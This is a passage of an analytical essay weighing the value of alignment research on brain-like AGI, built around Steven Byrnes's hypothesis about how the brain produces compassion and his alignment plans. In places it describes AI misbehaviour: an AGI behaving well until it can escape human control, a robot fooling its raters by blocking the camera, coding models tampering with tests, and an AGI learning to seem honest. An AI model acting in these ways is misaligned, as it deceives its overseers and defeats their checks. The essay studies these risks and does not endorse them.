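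Before a system exists, it is easier to show that a design is dangerous than that it is safe. One general flaw is enough to show danger, but showing safety requires ruling out every flaw, including those that depend on details nobody knows yet. Byrnes's reply is therefore a stronger defense of studying what can go wrong than of searching for the reward function he hopes to find.

The effect of a reward may also depend on the details of the learner. A reader pointed out to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a reward changes how an agent thinks and doesn't necessarily become what the agent wants. The reader suggested that well-chosen rewards could therefore produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that an agent trained on reward need not end up seeking reward, but said that nobody knows how to choose rewards that would have the right effect. If the same reward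 produces different motives in different learners, researchers can't finish designing it until they know what the learner is like.

Byrnes expects work on the brain's learning algorithm to contribute almost nothing to alignment, because that work is mostly about the cortex and the brain's drives come from outside the cortex. Still, he doesn't think it absurd to hope that the answer will become obvious once people understand the algorithm better.

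#### An upper limit on the cost of guessing

In 2016, Christiano worked out how much ignorance of the design can cost at most. Take the worst case, in which every possible design needs a completely different solution, and let *q* be the probability of the likeliest design. Someone who prepares for that design has a chance *q* of doing useful work. If they knew the design in advance, the chance would be 1. Knowing it would therefore make their work at most

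1 / *q*

times as valuable.

Suppose the most likely design for brain-like AGI has a 25% chance of being the one used, if anyone builds brain-like AGI at all. Not knowing the design then reduces the expected value of the work by at most a factor of four. With 5 people on brain-like AGI, 1,000 on LLMs, 5% spillover and logarithmic returns, a fourfold reduction would raise the probability of brain-like AGI at which working on it breaks even from about 5.5% to about 22%. If half the value of the work survived under any design, the reduction would be only a factor of 1.6.

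The limit is an average over lucky and unlucky bets. A researcher who bets on the wrong design may achieve nothing, so a group would do better to spread out over several designs. The limit also assumes that people can already describe the likeliest design well enough to work on it. Christiano could assume this because he was writing about AGI built with known methods. For brain-like AGI, some of the probability falls on designs that nobody has thought of, and *q* could be small.

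### Waiting for evidence

Dileep George, who now leads Astera's AGI programme, agrees with Byrnes about much of the technology. Both expect AGI to come from something like the cortex's learning algorithm, not from LLMs. But George was more relaxed about safety in *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, an interview he gave to Daniel Faggella while working at Google DeepMind. He expected AGI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

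Byrnes replied in 2024 that this might happen but should not be treated as settled, because societies often fail to solve obvious and severe problems. The Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly continued a huge programme to develop them. Early in 2020, commentators mocked fears of COVID by comparing the deaths so far with deaths from flu, even though cases were growing exponentially. People might respond to small accidents with AGI in the same way, or fix each one with a measure that fails on the next, more capable system.

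Even if the danger from AGI grows steadily, the problems it causes may not. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to win, so a government rarely sees a series of weaker attempts first. A capable AGI whose goal was to escape human control would have the same reason to behave well until it could succeed, so researchers who waited for evidence of the danger would wait too long.

George also hoped to keep AI as a tool that serves people. This matters for the plan to adapt, because people can experiment at leisure only on a machine they control. Byrnes asks readers to imagine a company, "Everything, Inc.", whose owner runs millions of AGIs that start and manage businesses on their own. Each AGI would know its business far better than the owner, so close supervision would only slow it down, and a rival that supervised less would win. Byrnes thinks somebody will start such a company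 if it would be hugely profitable.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would adapt in time, but they apply to every kind of AGI and don't show that anyone can do useful work on brain-like AGI today. Byrnes himself warns that alignment may be like cancer, which has remained hard to cure even though doctors have had plenty of patients to study. If decades of experiments can fail to solve a problem, a few people who can't run the experiments yet could also fail.

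#### DeepMind's policy of deferring some risks

Google DeepMind's position lies between George's and Byrnes's. Shah and colleagues think people should handle most risks of a new technology by releasing it in stages, watching for harm and then responding, because rules made too early often backfire. They reject this method for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. For those, they think researchers should work now on a risk if they can foresee how the abilities it requires might arise, and defer the others until more evidence is available.

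DeepMind has deferred work on the new risks that superintelligence would bring, and on the risk that an AI's goals might drift as it learns. Goals could drift if a model reasoned so powerfully while in use that it improved its own concepts and came to understand its goals differently. In 2025, DeepMind thought that models were far from being able to do this and that it might require significant changes in architecture. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn in this way, so DeepMind has put off one of the main problems he is trying to prepare for.

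The policy rests on two assumptions. The first is that the current paradigm will continue, at least for the roughly five years the researchers feel able to forecast. They argue that it has a large lead in expertise and investment, that its success discourages people from funding alternatives, and that no alternative shows similar promise. The second is that AI doesn't make large jumps in ability without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If this holds, researchers will see a deferred risk coming. Byrnes directly contradicts the second assumption by forecasting that a new paradigm could go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence after at most 30 person-years of work.

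Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if AI progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but so will the danger. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach. But they define the current paradigm broadly, as scaling up learning and search with better algorithms, and count AlphaGo as an example. A brain-like AGI built from neural networks and search might fall within that definition, and measures such as monitoring the system and restricting its access to computers could still be useful.

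It makes sense for a company whose products are LLMs to use its limited staff on those and defer work on other risks until there is evidence of them. That doesn't mean every researcher should do the same. If they all do, nobody will have studied those risks when the evidence appears, and deferring works only if somebody is watching for that evidence.

### What became of the alignment research of 2016

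The field faced a similar choice in 2016, when much alignment theory assumed no particular design for AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, worked on agent foundations. Some of its researchers thought people would need a far deeper understanding of intelligence before they could build a safe AGI.

Christiano argued that researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AGI, which developers would build with existing machine learning and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, and thought that alone was enough to make it a priority. Byrnes now argues similarly that a chance of more than 10% is enough to make AGI without LLMs worth thinking through.

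Christiano also rejected the idea that alignment could wait until AGI was built. If AGI might come from known methods, he argued, researchers could already see what kind of system they would need to align. Having the finished system might let them work several times faster, but it wouldn't turn a problem they had no idea how to solve into one they understood. Even a failed attempt would be useful, because strong evidence that prosaic AGI couldn't be aligned would give developers a reason to change their approach or coordinate.

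His picture of the system was only partly right. He expected superhuman AI to come from reinforcement learning, and imagined an automated organisation that learned to maximise its profits. LLMs instead got most of their early abilities by imitating text, and developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning only later.

One method from this period carried over to language models anyway. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from human preferences. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to act in ways that network predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Christiano later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021), and by 2022 the company was using the same basic method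 to train ChatGPT.

The method spread because it made products better, so somebody might well have developed it without any concern for alignment. It also did not solve the problem that had worried Christiano. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the people rating it as if it were grasping the object. People who rate an LLM's answers can be fooled in the same way.

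*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a mixed record. Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. A coding model that tampers with the tests it is supposed to pass is doing much the same thing. They also asked how people could supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of effort. That question is now central to DeepMind's plan, which uses AI to help people judge what other AI has done.

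The descriptions of what could go wrong in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have lasted better than many of its proposed remedies. Its suggestions for preventing side effects have had much less influence on how companies train LLMs. One was to penalise an agent for changing its surroundings, but the paper notes that a simple version would also make the agent resist changes by anybody else. Another was to penalise the agent for having influence, but the standard measure counts control of a button that cuts the power to a million homes as only one bit of influence.

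No leading company trains its models with results from agent foundations, but some ideas from the same theoretical tradition have been useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 how an AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so, long before any model could have planned such a thing. DeepMind's plan now has a section on this kind of deception. MIRI's researchers weren't trying to improve the LLMs of the 2020s, so they may still prove right about what superintelligence will require.

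MIRI itself hedged in 2016 by starting a second research programme, on machine learning. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* called it plausible that AGI would share many qualities with the systems of the day. Taylor (2016) set out eight areas for this research and required solutions to work on systems far more capable than any that existed. A method would be unsatisfactory if it depended on the AI never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. By that standard, learning from human preferences is unfinished, because it depends partly on the AI not finding ways to fool the people who rate it.

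According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano also expected AI resembling current systems to be easier to align than MIRI did. One of his reasons was that many problems about algorithms turn out to be either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. This gives some reason to hope that alignment has a solution, but a century is far longer than Byrnes expects to have.

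#### What researchers could test then and now

The record partly supports Byrnes's claim that broad design matters more than detail. The agents of 2017 were very little like ChatGPT. They were small networks that played video games and controlled simulated robots. The method worked on both because it needed only a system that could learn from reward and outputs that people could compare. Reward hacking also carried over, because it can happen in any system that learns from an imperfect score.

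But Christiano had an advantage that Byrnes lacks, because neural networks already existed in 2016 and researchers could try an idea on them the same week. As the networks grew, researchers could retest the idea on each new generation and fix whatever broke. Christiano thought that working with a concrete model already available was one of the best ways to make progress, even if AGI later required a major new idea, and today his reasoning favours working on LLMs.

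Research on brain-like AGI lies somewhere between Christiano's programme and agent foundations. It assumes a fairly definite kind of system, and researchers can test some ideas on small programs of that kind. But they lack a series of steadily more capable systems like the one that connected the simulated robots of 2017 to ChatGPT. George's programme at Astera, or one of the new companies building alternatives to LLMs, might eventually produce one. Until then, researchers can find out that a proposed reward function fails in a simple program or rests on a mistake about the brain, but they can't test it on successive generations of brain-like systems to see where it stops working.

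## What research on brain-like AGI has produced so far

Byrnes began studying brains and AGI safety as a hobby in 2019 and has had funding for the work since 2021. His results are the most direct test of premise 4, that people can make progress before the system exists. He has a general model of how the brain produces motives, a detailed hypothesis about compassion, and two plans for alignment, which are sketchy and much less developed than the neuroscience.

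### Learning and steering

Byrnes distinguishes the Learning Subsystem, the part of the brain that learns during life, from the Steering Subsystem, which supplies innate drives and is centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. *3. Two subsystems* places more than 90% of the brain in the Learning Subsystem, including the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum as well as the cortex.

Other people have proposed divisions similar to Byrnes's. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists Randall O'Reilly, who builds neural network models of the brain, and Dileep George among those who would probably endorse most of his. The closest match Byrnes has found is a 2017 book by George Ellis and Mark Solms, who draw the boundary in nearly the same place. Byrnes mostly adds an account of what the steering part has to compute.

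In this model, the learning part can only work out how the world is and predict what will happen next, so something else has to determine which outcomes are better. Programmers could influence an AGI's motives through its training environment, or by editing what it has learned to want, but Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important place to intervene. Evolution produced a reward function that leads some humans to care about others some of the time, so he set out to discover how it works.

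### How the brain might produce compassion

In *13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes could only indicate the kinds of algorithm to look for. He proposed a specific algorithm in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and a 26-page paper with the same title (2026) presents it for neuroscientists.

Genes can't specify in advance how a brain will store what it learns. Your knowledge that a friend is in pain is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and nothing labels it as being about a friend or about pain. Yet the Steering Subsystem has to react to that pattern and not to millions of others. Byrnes's solution to this problem has four parts.

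The brainstem has crude innate detectors, some for anything that moves like a spider and others for faces, human voices or a human way of walking. Byrnes proposes that all the detectors for people switch on a single Steering Subsystem signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".

The second ingredient is a set of small learning circuits that he calls short-term predictors. Each takes activity in the cortex as input and learns to predict one innate reaction. Once a predictor has learned what goes with spiders, it can trigger the fear reaction when somebody merely tells you that a spider is behind you. In the same way, the signal for another person can turn on when you think of someone who isn't in the room.

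The Steering Subsystem also controls attention, which determines when a predictor learns. If you are daydreaming about a singer when a spider appears, you shouldn't learn to fear the singer. So the brainstem first pulls your attention to the spider, and the predictor learns only while you attend to what you see.

The last ingredient combines the other three. One predictor learns to connect the cortex's concept of feeling stressed with actual stress in your body, and it learns only while you are attending to your body. When you notice your colleague Zoe, the signal for another person comes on, and for a fraction of a second you stop attending to your own body. If the concept of stress is active at that moment, it is probably because Zoe seems stressed. The predictor's output is the same as for your own stress, but because the signal for another person is on, the Steering Subsystem can treat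 the output as information about her, even though the genes don't specify what a stressed colleague looks like.

The predictor has to pause its learning while you look at Zoe. Otherwise it would soon learn that her stress doesn't predict stress in your body, and it would stop responding to her stress.

To get from this to compassion, Byrnes adds two more signals, which he draws in a circuit diagram. A simple formula captures the main idea:

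reward = *f* · *a* · *v*

Here *v* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is your arousal at that moment, which tracks how much is at stake for you. Suppose a friend is in pain, with *v* = −0.8, *f* = 1 and *a* = 0.5. The reward is −0.4, which gives you a reason to help. If the same person were an enemy, with *f* = −1, the reward would be +0.4 and you would enjoy their pain. With a friendly but intimidating boss, *a* might be 1, and the boss's feelings would affect you twice as much as the friend's.

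To Byrnes's surprise, the same circuit could also explain why people want to be liked. The detectors respond strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. Many of the rewards therefore come when people feel good while thinking about you, so you learn to want that in particular. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the results into four kinds of reward:

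| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Because thinking about a friend's pain is unpleasant, the circuit that produces sympathy also rewards you for looking away, deciding that they are fine, or coming to see them as an enemy, unimportant or less than a person. An AGI with the same drive might learn to do these things too.

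### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

Byrnes is very sure of the first two ingredients and feels fairly good about the other two. He calls the compassion circuit much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

Byrnes cites two experiments on rats that fit the hypothesis, but he points out that a simpler mechanism could also explain the results. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. In the other, rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. Rats might squeak in a certain way when they are happy, for example, and other rats might find the squeak rewarding.

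A better test would look for the signal for another person. Byrnes suggests finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, tracing where its output goes, and studying each group of cells it reaches. He guesses that the signal is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, an area with many small groups of cells involved in social behaviour. His hypothesis would gain support if one group responded both to the sight of another animal and to reminders of an absent one, and if silencing that group made the animal indifferent to others' distress but not to its own. If researchers searched the hypothalamus and brainstem thoroughly and found no such group, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. A connectome, a complete map of the brain's wiring, would make the search easier, and Byrnes thinks one for the mouse could be ready within years.

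The hypothesis also implies that an innate social drive can respond to what another person seems to feel, but never directly to what they see or think. This is because the Steering Subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none that could represent, for example, a saxophone. An innate reaction to someone's beliefs that didn't depend on any apparent feeling would be evidence against the hypothesis.

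Another prediction can be tested without a laboratory. People with low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, because they would respond weakly to people in the background but still respond to eye contact. Byrnes put this in a footnote and said he hadn't checked it. He doesn't consider it a strong prediction because many other things affect both drives, so a negative result would be only weak evidence against his hypothesis.

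Everyday examples are a poor test of the hypothesis because it is flexible. One reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier, or admire a competitor they dislike. The formula can explain both cases if *f* changes from moment to moment, and Byrnes hasn't worked out the other circuits that would calculate *f*. Until someone can measure *f* separately, it will be hard to find a social reaction that the formula couldn't explain afterwards.

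Another objection led Byrnes to add to the theory. A reader of *Social drives 2* (2025) argued that a desire for approval can keep a social norm going but can't start one, because somebody must already disapprove of breaking it. Byrnes agreed this was a good objection and proposed that social patterns first arise from non-social causes.

### From neuroscience to alignment

Byrnes called 2024 a "banner year" in that year's edition of *My AGI safety research*. For years he had suspected that social instincts depend on brief simulations of what others feel, but he had no worked example. In late 2023, he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked, and he spent early 2024 sorting out his confusion about social status. He spent most of the rest of the year finding a mechanism, with many dead ends. It took him about five years to get from the question to a hypothesis that others could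 test.

He then sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience and decided to spend 2025 applying it to alignment. The next edition of *My AGI safety research* compares this work to "laboriously wading through mud, waist deep". He gives several reasons why he found alignment harder than neuroscience. Questions about the brain certainly have answers, and much experimental evidence about them already exists. His remaining questions about the brain were also isolated gaps in things he mostly understood, whereas in alignment he was confused about nearly everything. At the end of the year, he wrote that he was still in the mud but in a noticeably different part of it. To keep his spirits up, he had also made a long list of what he had learned since 2024.

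His two plans date from 2022, when *12. Two paths forward* called them "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI".

In the first plan, developers choose what the AGI should want, such as to obey the law or to invent a better solar cell, and give it that desire directly. They might find the relevant concept in its model of the world and make the system treat it as good. The main gap is that the AGI would keep learning. Its concept of obeying the law would have to cover situations and technologies that nobody had thought of when the developers gave it the desire, and Byrnes doesn't know whether the concept would still mean what they intended. He is also uneasy because no animal or person has ever had motives of this kind.

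In the second plan, developers write a reward function inspired by human social instincts. Some people turn out wise and kind, so a reward function can lead to good motives in at least some circumstances. But those people grew up at human speed, in a human society, among others who could stand up to them. Byrnes's biggest worry in 2025 was that the instincts might work only while those conditions last.

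He came to see the plans as two points on a spectrum where every point faces the same dilemma. If developers keep using an imperfect signal to adjust what the AGI wants, it will eventually find situations where the signal doesn't match their intentions. If they stop adjusting, its desires may change meaning as it learns. He found the whole spectrum unsatisfactory but had no better ideas.

### What happened in 2026

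For 2026, Byrnes aimed to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove that it has no solution, or at least make progress towards either. A solution would include pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for reward functions and training environments, and a way to test parts of the plan in advance. His first question was what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do.

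He gave his answer so far in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which he published in July after four months of work. The notes are about social instincts because he has become much more pessimistic about giving an AGI its desires directly. Developers wouldn't copy all of these instincts, and he would leave out spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting on "friend". But he isn't sure that an AGI without a major human emotion could still recognise people's feelings properly.

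An AGI with sympathy alone would be disastrous, because it would want only to maximise pleasure and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In people, the desire for approval restrains sympathy by leading them to follow norms, respect what others want and take pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes therefore wants an AGI to have both drives, and he examines three ways the combination could fail.

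One risk is that the AGI cares about the wrong things. Human sympathy extends to some animals, and occasionally to teddy bears, but has often excluded slaves and enemies. An AGI's sympathy could likewise be too narrow to cover all people, or so broad that it spends resources on things that can't suffer.

Another worry is that decency may depend on the risk of getting caught. Byrnes says that when he feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out. A superintelligence could tell lies that nobody would detect. But he notes that people can also want to be worthy in the eyes of a fictional character or of Jesus, whom they can't hope to deceive or brainwash. He now thinks that pride in one's virtues can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

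The third is that sympathy might slowly outweigh approval, because an AGI that respected social norms could still nudge them towards accepting the heroin drips. Byrnes replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and could object to it. He also argues that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some setting in between should work. Nobody knows what that setting is, and his argument doesn't show that sympathy and approval would stay in balance as the AGI became more powerful.

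Byrnes suspects that the right way to develop pride starts from what a person enjoys. Someone might become a proud wine expert because the people they admire love wine, or because they love it themselves and come to admire others who do. An AGI that took its virtues from people it admired would probably learn to seem honest, which is easier to learn than honesty and earns the same approval. So Byrnes would first make it dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty, but he is unsure of the mechanism, which he describes as some kind of crosstalk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others.

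He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". Its job would be to work out how people can protect themselves from dangerous superintelligence and to tell them, even if they don't want to hear it. This is his favourite plan, though in the same passage he says he hates it and expects it to fail. For instance, people might ignore the advice, or the AGI might decide to carry it out by itself.

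The notes include some ideas for building such a system. Ordinary software for recognising faces and speech could replace the brainstem's detectors. The AGI would watch a lot of video of people, then solve problems for human partners, who would show when they were pleased. It would also need labels for the emotions in its model of the world. Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label those concepts, but there is no comprehensive model of human emotions to guide them.

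The work toward the 2026 aims has produced a clearer account of one design and its dangers. But the notes have no pseudocode or test procedures, and Byrnes writes that they fall far short of a plan that lists its assumptions and a way to check each one. He also isn't working on this full-time. Of the 19 posts he published between January and the end of August, only three came from the four-month effort, and several of the others are about LLMs. Next he hopes to explain differences in personality by differences in the strength of innate drives, which would help a programmer choose settings that lead to honesty. A reader who had looked into the subject warned him that there might be little to find, because research linking personality to genes or the brain is thin and scattered.

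The work has also helped Byrnes evaluate other people's proposals. One commenter on the notes suggested making AIs averse to risk, so that they would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that if people check an AI's advice before acting on it, they will sometimes reject good advice, which gives the AI a reason to say what they want to hear. He added that if they let the AI act unchecked, seizing power is no longer a gamble. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw but still thought risk-averse AIs could be trusted to act alone.

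### Experiments and neighbouring work

Nearly all of this research is theory. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes its circuit in words and diagrams but doesn't include a simulation. A simple simulation could at least show whether an artificial agent with the circuit's reward learns to help others or to look away from them.

An older simulation supports the general approach. *Social drives 1* cites 2009 work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who searched for the reward function that would make a simulated animal fittest. Fitness depended only on food, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best reward functions also took thirst into account, so the most useful reward differed from the goal itself. Writing a reward function that produces concern for others is a much harder version of the same problem.

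The closest experiment on current AI is AE Studio's self-other overlap project, which trains language models to have similar internal activity for matching statements about themselves and about someone else. The company tested whether the trained models would mislead a character who wanted to steal something. The share of deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in a small model and from 100% to under 10% in two larger ones.

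This is an encouraging result for LLMs, but Byrnes's model gives a reason to doubt that the overlap would last in a brain-like AGI. The AGI would keep learning after the training ended, and it would have a strong incentive to tell its own interests apart from other people's. Any overlap that didn't help it predict its own reward would fade, just as your response to Zoe's stress would fade if the predictor never stopped learning. Developers would need some way to protect the overlap, such as the pause in learning that Byrnes proposes for the brain. The neuroscience has therefore produced at least one specific design requirement, which researchers could test on a small agent.

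The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes a proposal to infer from data what objectives the brain's learning systems optimise. Byrnes is attempting something similar, mostly by reading published papers. If researchers produce the large brain recordings and wiring maps that the roadmap calls for, the data could settle questions that he can now only guess about.

### What outsiders think

The praise is mainly for the neuroscience. Asterisk called his account of the two subsystems a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature, but this doesn't show whether anyone can turn that account into a safe reward function.

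A reviewer of the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* doubted that Byrnes would ever find an explicit description of human values that programmers could write into an AI, but valued the research for two other reasons. A mathematical theory of agents has to be broad enough to include humans, and brain science can help check that it is. An AI that learns what people want may also need to know a few facts about them in advance, such as roughly how much computation a human brain can do. On this view, the work could be useful even if both of Byrnes's plans fail, though the reviewer wanted it to engage more directly with the mathematics of agents.

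One reader of his 2022 series wanted the field to make more bets of this kind but was underwhelmed by the progress so far.

### How much the record shows about tractability

The record supports a limited version of premise 4. One person, with some help, developed a testable hypothesis about human motives and can now explain in detail how several alignment ideas would go wrong. He has not found a solution that he trusts, and he is the main judge of his own progress on alignment.

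His failure to find a solution is weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Suppose that work on aligning brain-like AGI so far totals 20 person-years, and that a solution, if there is one, would take between 10 and 100,000 person-years, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale as in Cotton-Barratt's model. If a solution exists, the chance of finding it within the first 20 person-years is ln(20/10) / ln(100,000/10), or about 7.5%. Someone who initially put the chance that the problem has no solution at 50% should now put it at 52%.

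By the same reasoning, if a solution exists, one person working for another five years has a 2.6% chance of finding it, and ten people have about a 15% chance. These figures depend almost entirely on the assumed range. The record is too short to rule out true chances ten times higher or lower.

Most of this research is also the work of one person, Byrnes, so we can't separate the difficulty of the problem from his particular strengths. He trained as a physicist and taught himself neuroscience. Someone with a background in reinforcement learning might struggle more with the neuroscience and less with the reward functions, or might get stuck in the same places.

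Some evidence suggests that a second person adds a lot. Seth Herd, Byrnes's colleague at Astera, caught a critical mistake in an early draft of the two posts on social drives, and Byrnes completely rethought and rewrote them. Persistent questions from another reader led directly to two more posts. Newcomers could also learn from the series in months what took Byrnes years to work out, although they would need longer to judge whether he is right. Five of them working for four years would double the total effort in this example. Even if they didn't solve the problem, they would show whether people other than Byrnes can make progress on it.

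## Whether the work could hasten what it prepares for

If newcomers find out how the brain produces motives, people who want to build a brain-like AGI can read their results too. Premise 6 is that the work prevents more harm than it causes in this way. The shortage of researchers can increase the harm from adding one more, as well as the benefit, because an insight that somebody else would soon have published in a field of thousands might have stayed unknown for a decade in a field of five.

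The research could make brain-like AGI more likely to arrive before an LLM-based system that would have been easier to align. It could also make brain-like AGI arrive sooner, which would leave less time to prepare.

### Drives first, cortex last

In his answer, Byrnes applies differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. Nielsen (2024) defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes hopes that neuroscientists will understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, especially how they produce social instincts, and the cortex much later. If the cortex comes first, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and those who want to add compassion won't know how.

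Neuroscientists are working in the opposite order. He estimates that almost all the best researchers with a talent for AI study the cortex and the brain's other learning systems. They want to know how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, while he wants to know how the brain calculates that signal. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand than the hypothalamus and brainstem, because it repeats one design while they contain hundreds of circuits with separate functions.

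His publication policy follows from this. In 2022, he told a computational neuroscientist he hoped the details of the cortical algorithm would be the last thing anyone figured out about the brain, since they would help a great deal with building AGI and only slightly with making it safe. He promised to discuss them as little as he could, and admitted he hadn't always been careful. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he asks AI researchers to keep ideas that could lead to transformative AI out of public papers and code, and asks their managers not to base pay and promotion on publications. He allows exceptions where disclosure helps safety enough to outweigh the harm. He expects these measures to delay such AI only slightly, if at all.

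Some research, such as mapping the brain's wiring, could help explain both the cortex and the hypothalamus, so someone has to judge which it would explain better. Byrnes supports mapping because he expects it to reveal more about the hypothalamus. He argues that a map of the cortex would mostly record what one brain had learned and reveal little about how the cortex learns, much as the numbers inside a trained network reveal little about the program that trained it. In the hypothalamus, the wiring is largely what he wants to know, and researchers have traced few of those circuits except where a disease gave them a reason to, as obesity did for hunger. The argument is plausible, but Byrnes says the most anyone can hope for from such forecasts is to do better than chance.

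### Whether rewards also add capability

The policy works only if research on drives gives builders little that they need. *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a short 2025 post by Byrnes, offers an example in the policy's favour. AlphaZero gets +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing. If a programmer swaps the signs, the same program trains itself to lose and becomes just as good at it. In this example, the reward determines what the system uses its skill for, but the skill itself comes from the learning algorithm.

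In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, however, a better reward was part of what programs needed to play well. The game gives points so rarely that programs rewarded only for points learned almost nothing. Researchers eventually beat it with programs that were also rewarded for curiosity.

Byrnes accepts that some drives are like this. In *3. Two subsystems*, he separates the drives that any AGI would need from other human drives. The first group probably includes curiosity. It probably also includes a tendency to attend to people and speech, because a system with curiosity alone might study the shapes of clouds forever. He places social instincts in the second group. He also suspects that the first group is easy enough to build that a competent researcher might manage it after a couple of tries. If he is right on both points, a safety researcher who studies compassion gives AGI builders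 nothing important.

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, has a different hunch. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI researchers have neglected the brain's specialised training signals. He imagines these signals as a large amount of code that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain. To explain how they could become linked to concepts that did not exist when the brain evolved, he relies on Byrnes's theory, which he said he was "recently obsessed" with.

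According to Marblestone, even social drives help people learn. Someone who wants the respect of knowledgeable people will pay attention to them, remember being corrected and try not to repeat the mistake. Byrnes can answer that sociopaths are intelligent without the usual social drives, so the drives aren't necessary for intelligence. But someone building AGI would still want them if they made learning faster.

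Byrnes rejects the larger claim. *My AGI safety research* locates the "secret sauce" of human intelligence in the learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and he has said that a quite simple reward function would be enough for a misaligned superintelligence. Some readers of his post on reward functions partly supported him. He had contrasted a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with companies, which needed 15 years and $5 billion to teach a computer. The readers attributed much of the difference to the person's years of earlier experience and to roads designed for human drivers, and one concluded that rewards didn't seem to be the main cause. Their argument doesn't quite settle the question, since a child's drives influence which experiences the child seeks out.

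People also disagree about whether work on reward hacking would speed up AGI. A reader of *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, leaned towards thinking that developers must largely solve reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities. If so, every advance on it removes an obstacle for builders. The counterargument, from another forum discussion, was that developers will fix any loophole that costs them money by ordinary trial and error, for example by running a program before they reward the AI for writing it. On this view, a loophole that they never notice doesn't stop them selling the product.

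That would leave safety researchers with the problems that builders can ignore until it is too late. Byrnes makes the same assumption in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022). So premises 5 and 6 both depend partly on whether capability requires well-designed social rewards. If it does, companies will eventually pay for the research, and publishing it early speeds them up. If it doesn't, few other people will do the research, and publishing it is fairly safe.

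### What secrecy costs

Byrnes withholds his full argument against LLMs because, if it is right, publishing it could bring AGI sooner. If it is wrong, he adds, it is just as well that he doesn't spread it. He grants that publishing would also have benefits, but thinks the downsides mostly outweigh them.

But if his reasons are wrong, critics can show it only after reading them, and anyone who had moved to brain-like AGI because of his confidence could then go back to LLMs. Keeping the reasons secret withholds the evidence that could do most to settle premise 1. In the earlier example, a reader who gave his view a 20% chance of being right arrived at a *p* of 14%. A convincing argument would raise that to 60%, and a convincing refutation would lower it to 3%, below the break-even point of about 5.5%.

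It also hides disagreement among people who reach the same conclusion. A reader of Byrnes's 2023 post agreed that language models wouldn't reach AGI and likewise preferred not to explain why, but hinted that the missing piece was close to what companies were already deploying. Byrnes thought the most likely possibility was an AI without deep neural networks. They can't both be right about what is missing, so an outsider who treats their agreement as stronger evidence against LLMs may be combining arguments that contradict each other.

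Byrnes could show his reasoning to a few sceptical researchers who agreed to publish only their verdict. Readers would have to trust the reviewers and could not look for errors the reviewers missed, but they would no longer be relying on one person's confidence alone.

### Putting harm into the formula

The formula for marginal value counts only the good that a researcher does. Let *h* be the amount by which the researcher's work raises the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, and let *d* be how much more dangerous an unprepared brain-like AGI would be than whatever would have come first instead. The net value is then

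*p* · *s* · *g*′(*n*) − *h* · *d*

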